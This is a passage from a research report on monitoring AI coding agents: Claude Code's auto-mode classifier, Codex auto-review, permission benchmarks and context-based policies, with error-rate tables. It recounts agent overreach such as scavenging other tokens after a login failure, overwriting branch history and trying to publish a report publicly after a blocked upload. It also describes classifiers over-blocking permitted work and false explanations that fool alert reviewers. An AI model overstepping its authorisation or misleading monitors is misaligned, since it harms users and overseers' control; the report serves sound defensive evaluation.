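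*AgentGuard* (2026) added a guardrail to Claude Code and recorded unnecessary refusals in 58 of 300 cases (19.3%). The share of benign tasks completed fell from 49% to 42%, while abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. Completion fell by less than the refusal rate might suggest, perhaps because some agents found another way to finish or would have failed anyway. A benchmark that counts only alerts would not show whether a false alarm briefly interrupted a task or prevented its completion.

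### What a test set for engineering work needs

None of these tests includes a large set of complete, harmless engineering sessions that resemble intrusions throughout. Canale's simulated company comes closest on operations work, but its incidents stop before any diagnostic data leaves the company. A better test set would include the whole database repair, from the first look around the system to the upload of the logs, along with deployments, credential rotations and outages.

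Each of these sessions should be paired with a version that differs only in the fact that makes it harmful. For example, if the engineer has approval to send the logs to a supplier in the legitimate session, the approval in the harmful version could cover a different system. A monitor that flags both has detected the sequence of actions but missed the difference in approval. Zheng and colleagues pair cases this way for single operations, and the same approach would work for whole sessions.

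The log has to contain that deciding fact, and the session has to include a point where it could arise. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve items for each event, including the time, the person or agent responsible, the recipient, the approval and the state of the system before and after. They also searched for approvals in τ-bench, a set of 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations in which the agent must ask before changing anything. Users gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of them. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, and AgentDojo, which does include attacks, has no approvals.

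People who know the work would need to label each session against a written policy and record their reasons. It would help to label separately whether the agent had permission and whether it acted safely, and to keep disputed cases in their own group instead of deleting them. This review is slow. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) suggests using sessions already verified as safe to help find false alarms among a monitor's alerts. That could reduce the effort, although the safe sessions that are hardest to tell from unsafe ones are probably those that least resemble the verified ones.

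The number of sessions a test needs depends on what it is meant to show. A researcher would need about 43 hard scenarios per reader to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the one between 50% and 21% in CSTM-Bench, if the readers saw different scenarios. Showing that a monitor flags fewer than 1% of ordinary sessions takes about 300 sessions with no false alarms, or about 3,000 for fewer than 0.1%. Each session should cover a separate piece of work, because 300 variations on one deployment would mostly test for the same mistake.

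Some benchmark sessions should also be as long as real ones, which may run to hundreds of steps during an outage. Researchers would then need to report false alarms per action and per session for each type of work, along with the share of attacks the monitor catches at the same setting.

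## Judging an action against what the user asked for

A monitor that needs task context can start with the user's request, which is already in the session's record. The best-documented system that uses the request is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic described its design and published its error rates in March 2026, and outside researchers have since tested it on harder cases.

A request shows what the user wants to achieve, but it doesn't authorise every way of achieving it. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a repository and the agent deletes a colleague's branches, it is pursuing the user's goal, but nobody gave it permission to delete them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of harmless tasks, treats such overreach as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can finish the task and still cause damage. A monitor that checked only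 the goal would raise few false alarms, because legitimate work that resembles misbehaviour serves legitimate goals, but it would also miss most overreach, which serves legitimate goals too.

### Which actions the classifier judges

Claude Code approves many tool calls without running the classifier. These include calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, and calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. They also include file edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations outside the project and the launch of sub-agents, which take on part of the main agent's task.

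To avoid permission prompts, some users write very broad rules, such as one that approves any Python script. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier checking them.

In the database example, the agent could therefore read the service's configuration without a check. The classifier would judge the later steps, in which the agent fetches the password, tries to connect, compresses the logs and uploads them.

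### What the classifier reads

In March, the classifier's only inputs were the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic compared this selection with two others.

The version that read only tool calls blocked actions the user had plainly requested, but it also missed the fewest dangerous actions. Deleting a branch looks the same whether or not the user requested it, so a classifier without access to the request has to rely on how dangerous the action looks. This catches more overreach but also stops more legitimate work.

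When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool outputs to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. Anthropic thinks a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. An agent that oversteps while trying to help often writes a plausible justification just before it acts.

Anthropic gives no error rates for either alternative and doesn't say how the extra material affected false alarms. The material could plausibly have reduced them, because tool outputs might show, for example, that the agent had looked up a job's owner before cancelling the job.

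OpenAI chose differently for Auto-review, a similar feature of Codex. OpenAI says the reviewing model typically receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the tool calls. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same sessions, so it is hard to say which is better overall.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the input to Claude Code's classifier now also includes the project's standing instructions, which Claude reads too, and a note on whether the user has unsaved changes when a command might discard them. It excludes read-only lookups such as file reads and searches, so exploring a system with these tools can't make the classifier more likely to flag an agent. This exclusion probably prevents some false alarms on debugging, but it also removes evidence that might have distinguished a focused investigation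 from a search for anything valuable.

### Rules, exceptions and the user's words

The classifier applies its checks in a fixed order. It first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover four kinds of harm:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for instance by turning off logging
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust
- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work

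If an action matches a block rule, the classifier checks for an exception. If there is none, it checks whether the user authorised the action. The block rules are broad enough to match a good deal of ordinary engineering work, so the classifier relies on these two later checks to clear legitimate actions.

The exceptions are fairly narrow. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reproduced several of the March rules, including an exception for installing software packages. The exception covers packages that the project's files already list, provided the agent hasn't changed the list during the session, but not packages the agent chose itself. Willison objects that this could still let in a poisoned package such as LiteLLM, because a project may list a package without fixing its version. However, removing the exception would cause false alarms on many routine installations.

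The rules on user intent are also conservative. The classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

According to the current documentation, an approval must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. It normally covers one action, unless the user grants it as a standing permission. If the user tells the agent not to deploy before a review, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the review has been completed.

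Long sessions make this less reliable. Claude Code sometimes condenses an old conversation to save space, which can remove the message that stated a restriction. An approval could presumably disappear in the same way, and the classifier might then block an action the user had authorised an hour earlier.

Sub-agents need an additional check because they receive their instructions from the main agent in place of the user. An action that the main agent introduced without a request from the user would look fully authorised in the sub-agent's session. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still visible.

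Anthropic now separates "soft" rules, which a user's specific request can override, from "hard" rules, which it can't. The built-in rule against exfiltration is a hard one. In the database example, if the classifier considered the logs sensitive and the support system external, it could block the upload even though the engineer had explicitly asked for it. The engineer would then have to leave auto mode or run the upload personally, unless someone had already added the support system to the company's trusted destinations.

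### Two ways to use a credential

Anthropic's case of the agent that searched for other access tokens after an authentication error shows how the checks work together. The table compares it with a standard credential flow, in which an agent uses a project's credential for the service it belongs to.

| | Searching for other tokens | Standard credential flow |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Looks through settings and configuration files for any token that might work | Reads the project's credential and sends it to the matching service |
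| Block rules | One covers scanning credential stores for usable tokens | One may match because the action involves a secret |
| Exceptions | None applies | Standard credential flows are an exception |
| User's request | Covers the task, but not the search | Need not mention the credential |
| Verdict | Block | Allow |

The classifier allows the standard flow because a credential stored for a service normally comes with permission to use it there. The first agent's failed login did not give it permission to use other tokens.

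The first agent could have reported the error and asked the user what to do. A reply that named a particular token would probably have authorised its use, but "just get it working" would only have repeated the goal.

The distinction is harder to apply when a project stores its credentials in unusual places. An agent that opens three configuration files looking for the right password may look much like one that is trying every secret it can find. The classifier isn't given the files' contents, so its judgment depends on the file names, the commands and what the user said about the setup.

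### Accuracy on Anthropic's data

The classifier works in two stages to limit computation. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the first stage flags the action, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
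|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 calls were benign, the first stage wrongly flagged 850 of them and the second cleared 810, leaving 40 false alarms, about a twentieth as many. But the second stage also cleared another 39 of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts and raised the miss rate on real overreach to 17%.

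The 17% figure corresponds to nine of the 52 actions, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% after stage one isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The sample comes only from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission. The evidence it relied on did show the user's goal, but didn't authorise the action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions,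 but found no wording that did more good than harm.

The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include those that Claude Code approves without the classifier. If half were approved that way, the rate among the calls the classifier judged would be 0.8%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted environment where actions need no approval, and sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which rejected seven. The reviewer therefore rejected about 1% of the actions it reviewed, but only 0.07% of all actions.

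OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a separate sample of actions that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a rough false-positive rate, although some rejections may have been correct, since users often approve actions without looking closely. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, compared with the 83% Anthropic reports for real cases. The two companies used different actions, so the difference is weak evidence of which reviewer is more accurate.

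### Requests with unclear limits

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the agent knew too little about its environment. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tested ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of DevOps work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting old stored files.

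Each kind of work has 32 versions, which vary in how explicitly the user asks for the action, how many targets the request might cover and whether the environment is low-risk or high-risk. In the clearest version, the user names one job to cancel. In the vaguest, the user remarks that some old jobs within a range of ticket numbers could use attention.

A fixed rule uses the ticket number, the owner and the environment to determine which targets each request authorises. The test environment also contains similar targets that the agent must leave alone, such as another person's job with the same ticket number.

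Ji and colleagues ran the requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and recorded 253 actions that would have changed something. A second Claude model labelled each action by comparing it with the list of authorised targets, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 sampled labels. Auto mode's classifier evaluated 160 of the 253 actions. The other 93 were file edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't evaluate, so auto mode offers less protection where such files control live systems.

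| | Blocked | Allowed | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised actions | 22 | 47 | 69 | 31.9% false positives |
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 64 | 91 | 70.3% false negatives |

The classifier blocked 32% of the authorised actions and 30% of the unauthorised ones, so a block was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. Ji and colleagues note that the agent retried some blocked restarts, which inflated the number of false positives. But even without the restarts, the classifier blocked about 30% of each group. On Anthropic's data, by contrast, it blocked real overreach about 200 times as often as ordinary tool calls.

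Different workloads can explain most of this gap. Nearly all of Anthropic's 10,000 calls were probably routine and clearly permitted, whereas every action in AmPermBench is near the limit of what the user allowed. If the classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of such borderline actions in real use, they could make up at most one in 80 of Anthropic's calls, because a larger share would push the overall false alarm rate above 0.4%.

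A company whose agents do a lot of operations work could easily have a larger share. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later benchmark of vague DevOps requests, describes such requests as common in operational settings. It finds that agents built on various models act outside their intended limits.

The classifier also lacks information it needs. Whether the agent may cancel a job depends on who owns it, and the agent usually gets that information from tool outputs, which the classifier doesn't receive. The classifier has to rely on what it does receive, such as the number of targets or the word "production". Across all 253 actions, including those that skipped the classifier, the false-positive rate was 9.2% in low-risk environments and 34.8% in high-risk ones.

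Service restarts accounted for 13 of the 22 false positives. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode often blocked restarts in production even when the user had authorised them. An engineer handling an outage may need a restart to end it.

The rates of missed overreach also differ because Anthropic's 52 examples were noticeable enough for a person to reject or report, while the unauthorised targets in AmPermBench closely resemble authorised ones. The same classifier could do well on the first kind and poorly on the second.

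The disagreement is also partly about what counts as permission. AmPermBench treats a remark that a job "could use attention" as authorisation to cancel it, if the ticket number, owner and environment match. Under Anthropic's rules, the same remark would probably be too vague. The classifier may therefore have followed its instructions in some of the 22 false positives. Those blocks would still interrupt a user who expected the agent to understand the hint.

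### Measurements since auto mode became the default

Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and according to the current documentation it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. The version Anthropic described in March ran on Sonnet 4.6, so the error rates published in the spring are for an older classifier.

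The definition of a false alarm has also changed. The March rules that Willison reproduced blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a repository's main branch, which means uploading it without review. The current rules generally allow this, so a block that counted as correct in March could now be a false positive, even if the agent, the request and the code were identical.

Anthropic published several new measurements in August, but no new false-positive rate. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%) from a study of human approvers. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes made the classifier block legitimate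 work more or less often.

The closest figure on everyday use comes from Gusto, a customer where about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how many denials were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, with independent errors, a harmless session with 26 judged actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial. Most of the denials at Gusto could therefore be either false or justified.

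*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, gives some evidence of how much the user's words affect auto mode's decisions. In the main test of auto mode, the researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives a model, to make the agent propose particular calls. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Deferring to the user in this way should prevent many false alarms on requested work, but it means the classifier offers little protection when a user asks for something harmful by mistake.

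A user can also make a clear request without knowing what the resulting command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested such cases with 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked four of the 102 safe twins (3.9%). With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval system. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier's model, so these rates don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

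They also built their own approver, which first runs each command in a sandbox and reports what the command did. They varied what this approver could read to measure how much seeing the conversation helped.

| What the approver read | Safe twins blocked | Dangerous tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| Full conversation | 61.8% | 17.6% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 61.8% | 3.9% |
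| Full conversation and observed effects | 1.0% | 7.8% |

Letting the approver read the conversation reduced harm but increased false alarms. A prediction of the command's effects reduced harm further but left the false alarms unchanged, because the approver still couldn't be sure that the tool was harmless. Only a record of what the command had done removed nearly all the false alarms. The user's wishes were clear in these tasks, so the difficulty was determining the command's effects. In AmPermBench, by contrast, the effect of cancelling a job is clear, but the classifier needs to know whose job it is.

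## Using roles, environment and change records as context

A company normally records who owns a job, who is on call and which suppliers may receive its data, but users rarely repeat any of this in a request. A monitor that can look up these facts can clear some legitimate work that would look doubtful from the conversation alone. The same facts help it catch attacks. When Canale removed the tables that link people, devices and services, the share of attacks that the weaker language-model reviewer passed on to an analyst fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms.

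### The agent's role

A role policy lists what an agent may do in its job and what it must never do. In Azarafrooz's benchmark, the operations agent must stay within its runbooks, the data-processing agent may read approved sources and write to internal stores, and the code-review agent may not run code or access production. An approved restart of a live service is therefore routine for the operations agent but a violation for the code-review agent, even if the commands are identical.

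Role policies prevent false alarms when a job's everyday steps resemble an attack, as when a deployment touches many machines or a backup reads whole databases. They help much less with the early steps of an intrusion. Azarafrooz deliberately paired attacks with roles in which the early steps look like legitimate work and only the final act breaks the policy. For example, an operations agent's role allows it to read a configuration file, whether it is repairing a service or preparing a theft. A policy that forbade this would also flag every repair that required reading the file.

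Unusual outages are also difficult because runbooks cover only faults that somebody foresaw. An agent that repairs a new kind of fault may have to take steps that no runbook lists, and the monitor then needs a separate approval to clear the work.

### Trusted destinations

A monitor can check an upload's destination against a list of trusted repositories, storage and services. This clears many uploads that would otherwise look like exfiltration, including code pushes and backups to the company's own storage. Anthropic advises companies to start Claude Code's list with their source-code hosting and main internal services, which it says resolves the most common false positives.

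Whether an upload is acceptable also depends on what data it contains. Under Anthropic's default rules, a private repository may receive confidential material, but making it private is never enough to allow passwords or personal data. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of Datadog, which sells agent monitoring, recommend that teams decide which destinations may receive each class of data. For example, an agent may need to pass a password to an authorised tool but should rarely show it in a reply.

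An agent could be allowed to send a trusted support system ordinary logs but not a core dump containing keys. Claude Code's classifier may be unable to distinguish the two because its input doesn't include file contents.

The same settings let a company name its production systems. Until it does, the classifier treats any machine with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. This is a reasonable starting point, but it will cause false alarms on a test server whose name happens to contain one of those words. A destination list also doesn't prevent false alarms on legitimate work that resembles an attack but sends no data out, such as searching configuration files or reading a secret.

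### Incidents, changes and approvals

An open incident can explain privileged access if it matches the time, the system and the scope of the work. Matching the time alone is fairly weak. Suppose a company has an incident open 5% of the time, each affecting one of 20 services, and 95% of legitimate emergency access has a matching record. Malicious access at a random time, to a random service, would match much less often:

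| What has to match | Legitimate access that matches | Malicious access that matches | Likelihood ratio of a match | Likelihood ratio of no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 95% | 5% | 1/19 | 19 |
| Time and service | 95% | 0.25% | 1/380 | 20 |

Adding the service to the matching criteria makes a match 20 times stronger as evidence that a login is legitimate, but it barely changes how strongly a missing match suggests malice. If one emergency login in a thousand is malicious, about 98% of the logins without a matching incident would still be legitimate, so most of the resulting alerts would be about late or missing incident records.

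Matching an agent's work to an incident by service can also cause false alarms. An incident names the service that failed, but the repair may involve a database or network which that service depends on. A company would need a record of those dependencies to avoid flagging the repair. It should also check whether the incident is still open, not just whether a page arrived recently.

A change ticket for planned work, such as a deployment or a credential rotation, can explain why one account suddenly reads 20 secrets, which would trigger Elastic's bulk rule. Companies that deploy many times a day may not write a ticket for each release, but their deployment system usually keeps a record that would work instead.

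The scope of an approval matters most after the engineer or agent has entered a production system. A matching incident explains the entry, but it doesn't justify copying customer records that the repair didn't require. To catch this, the monitor has to compare the later actions with what the approval covers.

### Which program acted

Process ancestry, the record of which program started which, can show that a command came from an agent and not from the person at the keyboard. Sophos used activity trees in this way to trace alerts back to Claude Code and Cursor. The Hacker News suggests using process ancestry to narrow noisy rules by making exceptions only for programs an agent started, files in the agent's workspace or downloads from reputable sources. This would stop alerts on many retried downloads and oddly formatted commands.

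However, ancestry can't show whether anyone authorised the command. The Hacker News points out that the same actions can come from a harmless agent, one run by an attacker, or one hijacked by hostile text, and would therefore leave the credential rules in force.

A monitor also has to identify which programs are agents, which is difficult when an agent is a home-made script with no product name. Canale and Soulis tested this on Windows in November 2026. They built "behavioural twins", programs that start the same processes and make the same pattern of connections as an agent but communicate with an ordinary web service instead of an AI model. A detector that uses only this behaviour cannot distinguish the twin from the agent.

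Agent Detector also identifies the remote service. Its developers used 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs to compare it with two rules that look for an encrypted web connection together with a command shell. An agent counted as found if the detector caught it in at least three of five runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection and shell, script interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
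| Connection and shell, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Each rule raised four false alarms, on the three twins and an ordinary package installation. Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Canale and Soulis had corrected the tool after seeing it fail on some of these cases. The tool also found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and zero false alarms among nine programs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 34%.

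Each scan also ran within seconds of the agent starting, which made the agents easier to identify. Many AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool relies on Windows' temporary record of recent name lookups to tell them apart. In longer tests, these entries expired within one to five minutes, and the tool could then no longer identify an open connection. It found an agent that connected only intermittently in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. The tool normally scans once an hour, so it is better suited to learning which agents a company has than to establishing who ran a particular command, which requires a continuous record of processes.

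Process ancestry can be correct and still link a program to the wrong task. Canale and Soulis used a coding agent to run their tests, and in an early run their tool attributed one of the test programs to that agent. The agent had started the program, but the program belonged to the experiment.

An action also loses its ancestry when it reaches another machine. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the database's log may show only the engineer's account. Levine and colleagues recommend linking three identities for each action: the person or service that began the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account the receiving system accepted. Good links help investigators and reduce false alarms. In Canale's simulation, removing the list of who owns which device split the evidence about one person into two, and one method of combining signals raised 64% more false alarms.

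### Isolated workspaces

An isolated workspace is a container or virtual machine in which only the agent works. Anything recorded there belongs to the agent's session, which is why King and colleagues gave each session its own container. Anthropic runs each cloud session it hosts in a separate virtual machine with limited network access. Such a workspace doesn't normally contain a developer's saved browser passwords, so many of the credential alerts seen on developers' laptops should not occur there.

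Isolation works best for writing and testing code, when the agent can do its job with test data. A port scan or memory dump is much less worrying if everything the agent can reach is disposable. Isolation is less useful for incident response, because the agent has to leave its isolated workspace to repair a production system, and its actions there can still resemble an intrusion.

The monitor also needs records from inside the workspace, even when the agent's activity is separate from the developer's. Canale and Soulis's tool missed an agent running in a Linux virtual machine on the test laptop, because the Windows process list doesn't show what runs inside the virtual machine.

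Some ordinary steps in a workspace look suspicious without a description of its set-up. For example, a program on a cloud machine can request the credentials assigned to that machine. Claude Code's classifier blocks such requests until the company's settings name the identity that the task uses. Naming that identity allows a routine deployment step without allowing access to other credentials.

### Policies written for a single task

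*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a tool that uses a language model to write a policy before the agent starts. The policy states which tools the agent may use, what inputs each may receive, and why. The model reads only the user's request and context that the developer considers safe from attackers, such as user names, email addresses and file names. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy, so hostile text that the agent reads later can't change the rules.

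Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages. Forwarding them was appropriate only when the user had told the agent to act on urgent emails.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 (average of five trials) | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: no deletion | 12.2 | No |
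| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

With Conseca, the agent failed about one in seven of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Conseca's policies denied steps that a task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent didn't find another way. A better agent might fail fewer tasks. The security result is based on a single planted instruction, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

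A policy written in advance is a poor fit for debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task. A language model writes the first rules from the request and proposes updates as the agent receives new information. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each update would permit anything new. Progent applies updates that only remove permissions and holds the others for approval.

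On the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. However, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion of permissions automatically. They chose this as the worst case for security, but it is also the best case for harmless work because nobody refused the agent a permission it needed. When they fixed the policy at the start, the agent completed fewer tasks.

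An engineer debugging a service would probably be asked to approve more than 6% of updates, because debugging is less predictable than AgentDojo's banking, travel and office tasks. Too many requests would bring back the problem auto mode was meant to solve, with users approving prompts they have stopped reading. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool output could lead to looser ones. The solver can detect that a rule has become looser, but a person still has to judge whether the task requires the change.

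Prempti is simpler and uses standing rules instead of writing new ones for each task. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the security monitor Falco, describes it as an experimental addition to Falco that checks each tool call and allows it, denies it or asks the user. The default rules use the session's project folder as context, and Prempti asks the user before the agent opens files outside it. The rules also deny access to files that commonly hold passwords, including the environment files where many projects keep database settings. This could stop the agent at the second step of the database example.

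CNCF recommends starting Prempti in monitor mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them, so that a team can adjust the rules to its own work. CNCF gives no figures for how often the default rules stop legitimate tasks. Prempti receives only the call the agent declares, so it can't detect what a program does once it is running.

### When the stated context is false

Using this context assumes that it is true. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests. The claim was plausible because security firms do run such tests, but stating it more convincingly would not have made it better evidence.

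Canale measured how much false explanations can influence a language model that reviews alerts. In the simulation, a second model wrote the attacker's text, which could appear in a few fields of the log. Crude instructions to dismiss the alert almost never worked, but plausible accounts of routine or approved work sometimes did. The weaker reviewer dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any such text, and false explanations led it to dismiss 56% of the other 27 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 without such text. False explanations led it to dismiss 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt and no more in the next three.

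A monitor should therefore clear an action only if the supporting records are ones that neither the agent nor the requester can write. A ticket number in a message is still useful, because the monitor can look up the ticket and compare its time, system and scope with the action. But the requester may have opened the ticket and written its description. The name of a second approver, or a page from an automatic alarm, is better evidence because it doesn't come from the requester. For a security test, the best record is an agreement with the organisation under test that lists the systems and dates. A company monitoring its own network can check for such an agreement, but an AI provider usually can't see the target's records.

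Claude Code's settings partly follow this principle. The classifier ignores lists of trusted destinations stored inside a project, because otherwise a project's own files could add exceptions. Developers can't remove entries set by their company's administrators, but they can add exceptions that override some of the company's rules. Anthropic therefore provides a separate list of forbidden actions for limits that these exceptions must not override.

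Claude Code can also draft the list of trusted destinations, using the project's files and the addresses in commands it ran recently. This should prevent many false alarms with little effort. But the agent's past behaviour then helps determine what it may do next, and the user must accept or reject the whole draft before editing it. An administrator who checked the draft against the company's own list of suppliers would be a better safeguard than a developer who wants the prompts to stop.

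Independent records can be wrong too, so it makes sense to limit which alerts an explanation can dismiss. In the complete system that Canale recommends, fixed rules send the most serious alerts to analysts without consulting the language model. The model can close other alerts only when it reports high confidence. In three simulated runs, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and dismissed none of the other 25 attacks, although it dismissed four in three later runs. Under these rules, an analyst still has to review some repairs that look serious but have good explanations.

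### The database session with its records

If the monitor in the database example can look up every record it needs, it can account for everything up to the upload. The agent's role covers diagnosing services, the password belongs to the failing service, and that service has an open incident. Process records confirm that the agent ran the commands.

The verdict on the session now depends only on whether the company has approved this support system to receive these logs. If it has, the session is a look-alike and the monitor should let it finish. Without that approval, the upload is unauthorised, even though the session's log shows the same actions. The engineer's request counts as approval only if the engineer has the authority to approve a new recipient.

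Changing a different fact, with the rest as before, would affect a different step:

| What is different | Where the monitor finds it | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| The password belongs to another service | Secrets store's access rules | Flag the use of the password |
| The agent's role is code review | Role policy | Flag the attempt to enter production |
| The incident concerns an unrelated service | Incident system | Ask for another reason for the access |
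| The engineer typed the commands | Process records | Nothing, if the engineer has the same permissions |
| The service and its data are disposable copies | Workspace settings | Allow the upload if the logs contain no real secrets |

If the support system was left off the approved list by mistake, the alert stays open until whoever maintains the list confirms that the supplier is allowed to have the logs.

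## What happens after a session is flagged

A monitor might flag the log upload in the database example only because nobody added the supplier to the approved list. The harm from this false alarm depends on what happens next. The monitor could block the upload and let the agent look for another way, it could ask the engineer whether to allow the upload, or it could allow the upload and have someone review the session later. If the same alert keeps proving false, the security team could retune or silence the rule.

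| Response | If the work is legitimate | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent continue | The agent loses a step and may find another way | The action fails, but the agent may try a substitute |
| Ask the user | The work waits for an answer | The user may approve it |
| Review the session afterwards | An analyst spends time on it | The data has already gone |
| Silence the rule | Nobody is interrupted | Nobody is warned |

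### Blocking one action

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. Anthropic says this makes false positives tolerable because each one usually leads to a single retry. In most sessions, the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as data exfiltration. An agent blocked from sending an archive under that rule might not know whether the problem was the destination or the contents.

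After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses until the user approves the pending action. Users can't change these limits, which Anthropic intended to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. But according to its current documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the systems at the user's company, which suggests that the limits often interrupt legitimate sessions.

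When a session is unattended, there is nobody to ask about a flagged action. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a session when the number of refusals reached a limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A few false refusals therefore no longer end an overnight job, but a misbehaving agent can also keep trying.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the similar feature in Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn (the work that follows one user message). Old denials drop out of this second count, so false alarms don't accumulate over a long harmless turn as they would under Claude Code's running total. If the reviewer wrongly denied 0.9% of requests and its mistakes were independent, ten false denials in 50 reviews would almost never happen. The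 user can also approve a denied action for one retry, although the reviewer may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. In their illustrative sample, the agent continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the 720 reviewed actions.

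These figures don't separate false denials from justified ones. Recovery may be harder after a false denial because the agent may already have chosen the most sensible step. If the repair requires restarting a service, for example, there may be no safer substitute.

The second attempt can also be worse than the first. In one incident inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

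### When a second attempt looks hostile

In auto mode, an agent is supposed to try something else after a block, but endpoint monitoring has traditionally treated a change of method as a sign of a live intruder. The two approaches conflict less when the classifier does the blocking, because the refused action never runs and only the substitute is visible to the endpoint product. They conflict directly when the endpoint product does the blocking, as in Sophos's case of the repeated Python download. The agent may then receive an ordinary error with no instruction to stop, and treat it as a fault to fix.

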